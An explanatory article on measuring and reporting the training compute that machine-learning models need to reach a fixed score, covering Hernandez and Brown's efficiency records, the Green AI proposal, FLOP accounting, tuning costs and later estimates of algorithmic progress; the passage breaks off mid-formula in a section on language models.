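# Reporting efficiency alongside top performance in machine learning research

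## What does the proposal ask researchers to report, and why?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers compare these programs, called models, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. ImageNet, for years the best-known benchmark, consists of photographs that a model has to label. A common score on it is top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The top performance on a benchmark is the best score anyone has reached, regardless of the resources used, and researchers usually call it the "state of the art".

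A score can rise because researchers found a better method or because they put more computation into a known one, through a bigger model, more data or longer training. The amount of computation, called training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals.

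In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI asked researchers to report how much training compute a model needs to reach a stated level of performance, and the field to track the lowest figure over time. That lowest figure is an efficiency record, which OpenAI called "efficiency SOTA" in its post accompanying the paper. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less training compute to reach a given score. On this view, algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed score.

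A learning curve plots a model's performance against the compute used to train it so far. The compute needed for a chosen score can be read from the point where the curve first reaches that score. Plotting several models together can also show which of them had the better method. Hernandez and Brown did this for a set of image classifiers, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. VGG-11, a later network that does about ten times as much arithmetic per picture, ended at 86.8% top-5 accuracy in their runs, against 79.0% for AlexNet. A list of final scores would show that improvement, but not that VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet reached, and about 38% more to match AlexNet's final level. GoogLeNet, from the same year as VGG-11, finished only slightly higher, at 88.0%, but it reached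 AlexNet's final level with a sixth of the compute that VGG-11 needed to get there.

### The argument in steps

Hernandez and Brown did not lay out their case as a formal argument, but it comes apart into six steps.

1. Computer science judges a classic algorithm, such as one for sorting a list, by what it costs to reach a fixed result.
2. Machine learning mostly publishes top scores, and a list of top scores mixes units, tasks and amounts of compute, so nobody can read the pace of algorithmic progress off it.
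3. Comparing training compute at a fixed score removes much of that mixture, and the figures are easy to get, because they sit on the learning curves that every experiment already produces.
4. People with little compute can set efficiency records, so tracking the records gives credit to work that a list of top scores passes over.
5. A method that reaches a given score cheaply is a promising candidate for scaling up (training again with far more compute) and may then take the top score as well.
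6. Therefore researchers should report and track efficiency records as a norm.

Sorting methods can be compared by the number of operations they need, because they all produce the same sorted list. Quicksort, a standard method, needs on average a number of operations proportional to n log n for a list of n items, while many simpler methods need a number proportional to n². For a million items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 million operations compared with a trillion. Neural networks are harder to compare this way because their answers are only approximately right, and nobody has a measure of how hard it is to label photos in the way that the length of a list measures how hard it is to sort. Hernandez and Brown therefore choose a score and treat the task as finished when a network reaches it.

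The analogy is loose because the formula for quicksort covers lists of every length, whereas an efficiency record is one number at one chosen score. Hernandez and Brown recognized this. When a single ratio would be extremely large and mean little, they recommend looking at the whole scaling law, a fitted formula for how performance improves as training compute grows.

Hernandez and Brown give four reasons why top scores make overall progress hard to see. First, scores come in different units (accuracy, Elo points for games, BLEU for translation), and even gains in the same unit can be hard to interpret. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, because the first gain cuts errors about 500-fold while the second cuts them by less than half. Second, task difficulty has no common scale, so readers have to get a feel for each benchmark separately.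 Third, most papers report better performance without separating the gain due to the algorithm from the gain due to extra compute. Fourth, models exhaust benchmarks faster than they used to, which makes the first two problems worse. By Hernandez and Brown's count, reaching human-level performance took 15 years on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

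Comparing the compute needed to reach a fixed score lets researchers express progress in the same units on any benchmark, such as "ten times less compute". It also separates improvements in method from increases in compute. The measure can remain useful after models pass the test, because researchers can keep reducing the compute needed to pass it. But it does little to account for difficulty, since tenfold reductions in image labelling and translation could be very unequal achievements.

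Every experiment produces a learning curve, but only the people who ran the experiment have it unless they publish it. Hernandez and Brown got the relevant points of the curves for EfficientNet and the Transformer, the most efficient image classifier and translation model in their comparison, by asking the people who had built the models. This supports the case for a reporting norm, because the builders already had the numbers and could have published them with almost no extra work.

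OpenAI's post shows most clearly who would gain from the credit, because it describes progress with small amounts of compute as often the work of academic institutions. The prediction about scaling up is a different kind of claim, because it concerns how methods behave with amounts of compute at which nobody has yet tried them. Hernandez and Brown do not test this prediction.

The proposal was also meant to help forecast AI progress. Experts disagreed widely about how fast AI would advance, and the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Trends in hardware were fairly well known, but those in algorithms were not. OpenAI's post compares this to inflation. A unit of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so anyone comparing the two years has to adjust for the difference, as with dollars. The paper showed that the compute needed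 to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and OpenAI launched a public tracker to accompany it.

### Precedents from older fields

Researchers in several older areas of computing had already compared algorithmic gains with hardware gains over decades, and Hernandez and Brown used two collections of such data. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, mixed-integer programming, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For many of these tasks, Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware.

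Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with about half of the gain coming from hardware, though Grace calls these estimates very noisy. SAT solvers in recent competitions improved by 5 to 15% a year, while some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year. Grace advises readers to treat many of the estimates as "optimistic rather than representative", because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast, and easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones.

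Machine learning was the only field in Grace's survey for which she had accuracy figures but no data over time on the resources needed to reach a fixed result. Reported accuracy in parsing, or working out the grammar of a sentence, rose from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. This may be stagnation, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told a colleague of Grace's about a translation researcher whose system scored about 0.37 on the BLEU scale, compared with 0.35 for the competition. Davis was unimpressed, but the expert in his department told him that two points of BLEU were really hard to gain.

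The smoothest trend came from *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). Mixed-integer programming means finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many factories to keep open. Companies pay for software that does this, so there are dated releases to compare. Bixby recompiled twelve releases of a solver called CPLEX for identical machines and ran each on 1,892 real-world problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. For each pair of consecutive releases, he took the geometric mean of the ratios of their solving times. Multiplying these averages together gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000 times. Gurobi, a newer solver, started out about as fast as the last of those CPLEX releases and then became 16.2 times faster.

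The product is about 470,000, or nearly 19 doublings. Over 21 years, that is the doubling every 13 months that Hernandez and Brown report. Hardware improved about 1,500-fold in the same period. They caution that Bixby was the chief executive of the company that sells Gurobi, designed the benchmark himself, and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. His account also shows that efficiency in released software can lag well behind ideas. The biggest single jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the CPLEX developers set about adding some thirty years of published theory to the code.

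Hernandez and Brown describe the trend as based on total solving time over all the problems, but the 29,000-fold speed-up is a product of averages, and Bixby calls it a projection. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct test of the first of those CPLEX releases against the last, on 1,734 problems. The average speed-up was 67.9-fold. At that rate, solver speed doubled about every 32 months, which is slower than hardware improved.

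Both figures have weaknesses. The direct figure is much too low for hard problems. The 1991 release solved only 15% of a similar problem set within the time limit, so most of its times in a direct test are the limit itself. If it would have needed ten years for a problem that the 2007 release solves in 100 seconds, the test would show a gain of 300 times, when the true gain is about three million times. The chained figure of 29,000 was never measured on a fixed set of problems. Each link uses a different set, because Bixby left out the problems that neither release in a pair could solve.

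Later work supports a more modest version of the precedent. Koch and colleagues, at least one of whom worked for a solver company, estimate that mixed-integer algorithms improved around 50-fold between about 2001 and 2020, while hardware improved about 20-fold. They think the figure for algorithms is a considerable underestimate. Algorithms for linear programming, where no quantity has to be a whole number, improved only about ninefold. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

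People cared enough about all of these problems to keep records on them. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveyed algorithms more broadly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes that literature and reports that only 30 to 43% of algorithms improved faster than hardware on problems of size one million. The precedents show that algorithms can contribute measurably and on the same scale as hardware, but they give no reason to expect a 13-month doubling anywhere else.

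### Green AI: similar numbers for other reasons

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) asked for much the same reporting a year before the OpenAI paper. Hernandez and Brown do not cite it, though the technology news site VentureBeat pointed out the earlier proposal when it covered OpenAI's announcement. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues were worried about the carbon emissions and expense of so much computation, and about people who could no longer afford to take part, especially students and researchers in poorer countries. They called research that in effect buys better results with massive computation "Red AI", and argued that the gains from adding computation were shrinking. For example, the image classifier ResNeXt used almost 35% more arithmetic per picture than ResNet and was half a percentage point more accurate.

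To show how little the field focused on efficiency, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and recorded the main contribution claimed in each. Improving accuracy or a similar measure was the goal of 90% of the papers from ACL (language processing), 80% of those from NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and 75% of those from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result. At NeurIPS, 55% of the papers targeted efficiency if one counts mathematical bounds on how performance improves with more examples or steps. The sample is small. If the 60 papers were split evenly, a single paper shifts its conference's figure by five percentage points. The survey also recorded only what researchers aimed to improve, not whether they reported their compute.

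The remedy was to report efficiency alongside accuracy, starting from a simple formula for the cost of a result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments run to tune the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts. The formula omits some factors, such as how many times training passes over the data, but it counts the tuning experiments, which can account for most of the computation. Schwartz and colleagues mention a DeepMind study that tried 1,500 settings for one type of language model, and a Google project that trained more than 12,800 networks in search of a better design.

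The proposal asks researchers to report a count of floating-point operations, the same unit that Hernandez and Brown chose. It first considers carbon emissions but rejects them as impractical, since they depend on the local electricity supply and vary by place and hour. Electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) does not, but two models with the same number of parameters can do very different amounts of work.

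The two proposals agree on the unit, and both favour publishing performance as a function of compute and recognising small-budget work. Neither calls for an end to competition for top scores. Schwartz and colleagues call Red AI valuable and describe their alternative as an option, and Hernandez and Brown accept that people ultimately judge algorithms by performance.

Green AI and Hernandez and Brown still measure efficiency differently, because their aims differ. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run of an already optimised model. EfficientNet, which set their 44-fold record, owed much of its performance to an automated search over network designs. The Green AI formula would count the compute used in that search, but their figure leaves it out. Conversely, a technique that makes a model easier to tune may save dozens of failed runs and so lower the Green AI total without changing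 the efficiency record. Hernandez and Brown list this gap between the final run and total development among their main limitations.

One number would not satisfy both requests. Schwartz and colleagues want papers to report the compute behind whatever result they present, for running the model as well as training it. An efficiency record needs the compute a model used to reach one agreed score, often partway through training, so that other people's models can be compared at the same point. A paper's total FLOP may therefore not be enough for a reader to place it in a table of records.

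Hernandez and Brown differ most from Schwartz and colleagues on what should happen after somebody finds an efficient method. Hernandez and Brown hope a laboratory will scale it up, which may mean using all the compute saved, and much more, on a larger training run. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to use less compute, or to let people with small budgets take part. They would not forbid the larger run, but they would want the paper to report all the compute it required, including tuning.

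## How is an efficiency record calculated, and in what unit?

The 44-fold figure comes from doing one multiplication twice, once for AlexNet and once for EfficientNet-b0, the smallest network in the EfficientNet family. Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level that a public re-implementation of AlexNet reaches. (The original AlexNet paper had reported 83.0%, possibly with a different way of scoring.) They then calculated how much arithmetic each network needed to get there:

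training compute = epochs × FLOP per image × images per epoch × 3

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, which for ImageNet is 1.28 million images. The FLOP per image is the number of operations needed to run the network forwards on one image. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the answer less wrong. In most layers this takes two calculations of the same size as the forward one, one for the adjustment to that layer and one for the error passed back to the layer before it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, measured this on a simple network and found a ratio of two to one in every layer except the first, which has no earlier layer. A forward pass plus a backward pass with twice as many operations gives the factor of 3.

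For the two networks, the sums are:

AlexNet: 90 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 4 × 0.39 billion × 1.28 million × 3 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The number of images and the factor of 3 are the same in both lines and cancel out, so the ratio of 44 depends on only four numbers. Four other networks held the record in between. The table also splits each gain into the part from needing fewer epochs and the part from doing less arithmetic per image.

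| Network | Date | Epochs to target | FLOP per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper images | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | Sept 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
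| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per picture as AlexNet but was more efficient overall because it needed far fewer epochs. ShuffleNet needed three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet but only a fourteenth as much arithmetic per picture. EfficientNet-b0 needed less arithmetic per picture and fewer epochs than AlexNet, with most of the improvement coming from the fewer epochs.

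The doubling time is the number of months divided by the base-2 logarithm of the gain. A 44-fold gain over 84 months is about 5.5 doublings, which gives a doubling time of a little over 15 months. A line fitted through all six records gives just under 16, which matches the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report.

Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and each such pair can be counted as one FLOP or two. The 0.77 billion figure for AlexNet counts it as one. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, counted the multiplication and the addition separately, as Epoch AI does today, and arrived at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the same network over the same 90 epochs. Counting them separately doubles both sides of the 44-fold ratio and so leaves it unchanged, but a comparison between one model's figure from the 2020 paper and another's from a different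 source could be off by a factor of two.

### How easily the figure moves

Much of the ratio depends on the original team's decision to train AlexNet for 90 epochs. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs, and the other 28 added the last 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown point out that the gain would have been 30-fold if the team had stopped at 62.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network, had an even larger effect. The standard recipe cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many of the newer networks reached the target at epoch 31, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The usual recipe for EfficientNet-b0 starts with five epochs of warm-up, longer than the four epochs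 the network needed for the record, so one of its designers, Mingxing Tan, reran it with one epoch of warm-up.

The ratio is also imprecise for smaller reasons. The paper counts whole epochs, so if EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy soon after its third epoch, the true ratio would be closer to 59. A network's size also has to suit the target. Hernandez and Brown found that shrinking ResNet-50, a larger network from 2015, cut the compute it needed to reach AlexNet's level by a factor of 2.1. AlexNet needed no such adjustment, since the target was its own final score.

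In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) object to this kind of comparison more generally. They argue that if method A almost matches method B and trains much more efficiently, this proves little unless somebody has also tried to make B train efficiently. They also warn that settings which speed up early learning can damage the final result. In one experiment on a large image classifier, a short training schedule reached good accuracy much sooner than a long one but finished clearly lower. A method may therefore be the first to reach a given score but never reach a slightly higher one.

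Hernandez and Brown's smoothing had no such drawback, and they tuned very little. In a public contest for records, people would have a reason to tune much harder for the exact target, and the objection would then be stronger.

Hernandez and Brown think their 44-fold figure is, on balance, too low. Only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet-level accuracy, and the re-implementation they used probably started from better initial values than the original. The doubling time is also less sensitive to error than the ratio, because it depends on the ratio's logarithm. A 30-fold gain would mean doubling every 17 months instead of every 15 or 16. Even if the 44 were four times too high, the doubling time would lengthen only to about two years.

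### A mismatch in the public tracker

OpenAI's tracker used a different unit, the teraflop/s-day. This is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a trillion operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In this unit, AlexNet's total is 3.1 and EfficientNet-b0's is 0.069, which agrees with the paper.

The tracker's entries for a harder target, 92.9% top-5 accuracy (the level of ResNet-50), are inconsistent. They list 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50, 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1 (a slightly larger version of b0), and a reduction factor of 10, but 17 divided by 0.75 is about 23. The same three numbers appear in a 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, the tracker's GitHub page.

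A missing factor of 3 probably explains part of this. EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs to reach the target, and Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, report that it uses 0.70 billion FLOP per image. Without the factor of 3 for the backward pass, the total is 0.74 teraflop/s-days, almost exactly the listed figure. With it, the total is 2.2. The 17 teraflop/s-days listed for ResNet-50, however, is close to the total for a full 90-epoch run with the factor included. The formula printed in the 2020 paper also lacks the factor, although the AlexNet-level totals listed with the formula include it, so the mistake would have been easy to make.

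Counting both networks the same way gives a reduction by a factor of about 7.6, which matches neither the 23 nor the 10. This whole calculation was reconstructed from the published inputs, and it does not explain the 10. One guess is that the 10 came from a related finding by Hernandez and Brown, that EfficientNet-b0 matches ResNet-50's performance with a tenth of the compute per answer.

The dates are also inconsistent. Hernandez and Brown put the gap between ResNet and EfficientNet at four years in one place and three and a half in another. A 7.6-fold gain over either period means doubling every 14 to 16 months, so their published figure of 17 months is still roughly right. But two people dividing the numbers in the tracker, a table the proposers built themselves, could get answers that differ by more than a factor of two.

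### Other tasks, and the limits Hernandez and Brown state

The same method gave larger gains in translation. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, matched Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier, on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. This figure is Seq2Seq's 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP divided by a fifth of the Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because the Transformer matched Seq2Seq's performance about 20% of the way through its training run.

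A factor of five in that gain comes from replacing a group of models with one. OpenAI's 2018 analysis had put the training of one Seq2Seq model at 93 teraflop/s-days. The tracker lists 465, exactly five times as much, and labels the entry an ensemble, meaning several models that answer jointly. The comparison is still fair if reaching the target score took an ensemble. A second translation comparison, with a stronger system and a gap of only a year, gave a ninefold gain.

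In Go, AlphaZero needed about eight times less compute to match its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Its full training run used 4.4 times less compute, and it caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its own player from scratch to the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Some of the original compute was needed because the game's makers changed the rules roughly every two weeks over ten months of training. Hernandez and Brown treat the two games separately from the other results because each reflects one research group's work over a short time.

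They acknowledge that they have little data and decline to forecast from it. They also expect the method to understate progress, because it starts counting only after somebody has reached the target. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own leap in 2012, although earlier methods might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match it. They suggest fitting scaling laws to the older methods to estimate how much compute those runs would have needed.

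### What each unit captures and misses

Hernandez and Brown chose FLOP partly because arithmetic, rather than memory or communication between machines, had usually been the limit in their own research. Schwartz and colleagues wanted a measure that stays the same across laboratories, years and machines. Anyone can calculate FLOP from a network's design without running it.

The unit, FLOP, has no formal, universal definition, according to *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of ways to train networks more efficiently. Two counts of the same computation can differ by a factor of 2 depending on how they treat a multiplication followed by an addition, and by a factor of 3 if one of them leaves out the backward pass. The count also usually ignores numerical precision, though chips do low-precision arithmetic much faster. OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted every addition or multiplication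 the same way at any precision, and OpenAI acknowledged that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer in a footnote reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

The more serious problem is that less arithmetic doesn't always mean a shorter running time. Schwartz and colleagues argued that FLOP correlates strongly with running time, but the correlation can fail across different designs. Tan and Le list 0.39 billion FLOP per image for EfficientNet-b0 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, and the two are about equally accurate. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) timed both on the same graphics card, and EfficientNet-b0 was slightly slower despite using about a tenth of the arithmetic. It processed 510 images for every 536 that ResNet-50 processed.

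Although that test timed the networks while they were answering, the same causes apply to training. A chip spends time fetching numbers from memory as well as multiplying them, and it sits partly idle when each small operation has to wait for the previous one. *The Efficiency Misnomer* gives another example, a technique that breaks large matrix calculations into smaller ones. It can cut a network's FLOP by 75% and still make it slower on graphics cards, which work best on one large multiplication.

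EfficientNet-b0 holds the 44-fold record partly because Tan and Le designed it to use few FLOP, the unit in which the record is measured. They found the design with an automated search that rewarded high accuracy and low FLOP together, and they chose FLOP over speed because they had no particular device in mind. The 44-fold saving in arithmetic is real, but a team training on graphics cards should expect a smaller saving in time.

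The number of parameters is a worse measure. Dehghani and colleagues show this with the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. They took one version of the network, changed only the size of the patches, and recorded three measures of cost:

| Patch size (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | FLOP per image (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
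| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.5 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.6 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The network with the smallest patches has the fewest parameters of the four but uses the most FLOP, 84 times as many as the network with the largest patches. Small patches make a longer sequence, 785 items against 17, and every item passes through the same parameters. Large patches need a slightly bigger input layer, which adds parameters but hardly any computation.

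These four networks don't all reach the same accuracy, so the table doesn't show which one would hold an efficiency record. Another comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, of several families of image classifiers, comes closer. EfficientNets were among the best choices at their levels of accuracy when measured by parameters or FLOP, but Swin Transformers beat them in images processed per second on a graphics card. A record based on speed would therefore have had a different holder from one based on parameters or FLOP.

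Parameter counts are also misleading when a network reuses the same parameters. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of why efficient language models often run no faster in practice, notes that this sharing lowers the count without reducing the computation.

Wall-clock time measures how long researchers wait, and it includes the memory delays that FLOP leaves out. It also depends on the chip, the software, the programmer's skill and whatever else the machine is running. Twice as many chips may halve the time without reducing the computation. OpenAI's post accompanying the 2020 paper treats training speed as a sign of how well a method can be spread across many machines, which is useful to know but separate from how much computation the method needs.

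Hernandez and Brown accept that institutions ultimately care about dollars. Renters pay in proportion to time, while owners have to count wear on their hardware. But a price can fall because of better chips, cheaper cloud services or fuller use of each chip, as well as better algorithms. In the public contest DAWNBench, the price of training to ResNet-50's level of performance fell 184-fold, while Hernandez and Brown estimate that the FLOP needed fell about tenfold.

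Electricity use is fairly easy to measure, because many graphics cards record their own consumption. Like running time, though, it depends on the hardware, so researchers with the newest machines get better figures. Schwartz and colleagues rejected carbon emissions as a measure of efficiency, but emissions are still the right figure for someone who wants to know how a particular run affects the climate.

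The number of training examples matters most where data is scarce, as with medical images or rare languages. Ranking networks by examples can also reverse their ranking by FLOP. Wide ResNet-50, another network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison, matched AlexNet's performance in 7 epochs instead of 90, a 13-fold improvement when counted in examples. But it needed about 15 times as much arithmetic per image, so it used 16% more training compute than AlexNet and would never have held the compute record.

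Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure and plotting a curve for each. They note that the measures mostly agree within a single family of models, so the choice of unit matters most when comparing very different designs. FLOP is the most defensible main unit for a record meant to run over many years, because the other measures shift as chips and prices change. For someone deciding what to train next month, time or money on the machines at hand is more useful.

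### The final run and everything before it

The calculations so far cover a single training run. They include E and D from the Green AI formula, Cost ∝ E · D · H, add the number of epochs, and in effect set H, the number of tuning experiments, to 1.

In practice H can be huge. OpenAI's 2018 analysis calculates the compute used in Google's search through 12,800 networks, each trained for 50 epochs on 50,000 images. Training one network took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the whole search took 1.9 × 10²¹. Counted the same way, that is about 160,000 times the compute of the training run that set the EfficientNet-b0 record. EfficientNet came from a different search, which may have used much less compute, so this figure only indicates the possible scale.

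Setting H to 1 is reasonable for some purposes, because a search happens once and afterwards anyone can copy the design and do only the final run. But a researcher who wants to use the method on new data may have to tune it again, which adds to the computation they need.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to put tuning on the page. The team overlaps with the one behind Green AI. Researchers who tune a model already train it many times with different settings, and usually publish only the best result. Dodge and colleagues ask them to use all those results to plot how good the best model would be, on average, after 1 trial, 2 trials, and so on. If the settings are random draws, the expected best score after n trials is:

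E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over every score v seen in the trials, and V is the score of one random trial. P(V ≤ v)ⁿ is the chance that all n trials score v or lower. Subtracting the chance that they all score below v gives the chance that the best score is exactly v. The curve can be computed from trials already run.

Dodge and colleagues trained two models to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. One was logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the other was a small neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials each, but the neural network did better with more. Reporting only the best of 50 trials would have hidden this. The same number of trials can also take different amounts of time. One run of the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while one run of logistic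 regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

A second test measured the budget in time and compared three ways of feeding word meanings into a classifier. The fastest was best below about two hours. ELMo, a pretrained language model, was best with its parameters frozen between about six hours and a day. With ten days, it was better to let ELMo's parameters change during training.

The curves can also reveal unreported effort. Dodge and colleagues expected to need 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics card, to match the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model. The original paper did not mention such a search. BiDAF's developers may have had good intuitions about the settings or tuned the model heavily by hand.

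In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low, because it treats the recorded trials as if the same one could be drawn twice. Suppose three trials scored 30, 35 and 40. For the best of two, the formula gives 37.2. But the three possible pairs of different trials have best scores of 35, 40 and 40, which average 38.3. Tang and colleagues supply an unbiased formula that can be used for the plot instead.

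No budget is entirely fair. Dodge and colleagues concede that researchers have years of experience with which settings are worth trying on a familiar model, and nobody can quantify that experience.

Reading such a curve at a fixed score gives an efficiency record that includes tuning. In the film-review test, the neural network needed 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. Multiplying the number of trials by the compute per trial gives the total compute that someone starting without good settings would need to reach that score.

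### What a paper would need to publish

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute without the authors' help. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts operations from the model's design. The other multiplies the number of chips by training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed used, which is typically 30 to 50% in large runs. In 2018, OpenAI tried both on AlexNet and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the count and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from the hardware method.

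Such close agreement is lucky, because Epoch AI's most confident category of estimate allows for an error of up to a factor of 3 in either direction, which is larger than the 1.8-fold step from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0. Both methods also give the compute for a whole run, but an efficiency record should include only the compute used until the model reached the target. For EfficientNet-b0, the point at which that happened was the only input Hernandez and Brown had to ask for.

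For other people to calculate a model's efficiency in full, a paper would need to include:

1. The benchmark, the exact scoring method and the training data. If training started from an existing model, the compute that went into that model belongs in the total.
2. The learning curve as a table of numbers, with the score after each stated number of training examples. This lets readers choose their own target, including one that nobody had thought of when the paper came out.
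3. The FLOP for one forward pass on one example, the multiplier for the backward pass, and whether a multiplication plus an addition counts as one operation or two. With the learning curve, this is enough for a record of the kind Hernandez and Brown proposed.
4. The type and number of chips, the hours of training and the numerical precision, so that readers can work out time, and estimate energy and money at their own prices.
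5. The number of tuning runs, the compute they used in total (failed runs included), how the researchers chose the settings, and the score of each run.

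## What have efficiency measurements shown about the pace of progress?

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure came from one benchmark and a handful of networks. Researchers have since tried to measure algorithmic progress across hundreds of models. Nearly all find that it is fast, but their estimates vary widely. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates for language models in a 2026 review, *The Least Understood Driver of AI*. Including margins of error, the estimates range from about 1.1-fold to about 300-fold a year. A twofold pace means the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every year. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a quarter at the lowest rate and by a factor of 27 million at the highest.

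### Two ways to measure the pace

Hernandez and Brown used the simpler method. They plotted compute against time for one level of performance and drew a line through the successive efficiency records. The slope of the line is the pace of progress. This method needs few assumptions, but each line has only a few points because most models never set an efficiency record.

The alternative is a regression, which can use every model with a known compute, score and date. In its simplest form, the researcher fits this formula to the data:

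score = a + b · log(compute) + c · year

Here b is the effect of compute on the score, and c is the improvement per year among models with the same compute. A year of progress raises the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(c/b). Because the estimated pace depends on the ratio c/b, an error in b distorts it as much as an error in c.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a more elaborate version to more than a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They had found that Hernandez and Brown's method depends too heavily on the chosen performance target. An early network may need only a little more compute than a later one to reach an easy target, but vastly more to reach a hard one, so a hard target makes better algorithms appear responsible for almost all the progress. They calculated that the choice of target could change the 2020 estimate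 of the pace by about a factor of ten.

For compute, Erdil and Besiroglu's regression gave b = 0.154 and c = 0.159. The ratio c/b is 1.03, so a year of better methods was equivalent to having about 2.8 times as much compute, and the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months. They report a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

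The same regression estimates how much each factor contributed to past improvements. Better algorithms account for 65% of the fall in errors between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and more compute for the other 35%. Between AlexNet and a large Vision Transformer, algorithms and compute account for about 44% each, and extra training images for the rest.

### Language models, and an objection

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and eight colleagues, covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The team scored them on how well they predict the text in two fixed collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank, and fitted this formula:

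L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−α_year · t) + (B / D^β) · e^(−β_year · t)

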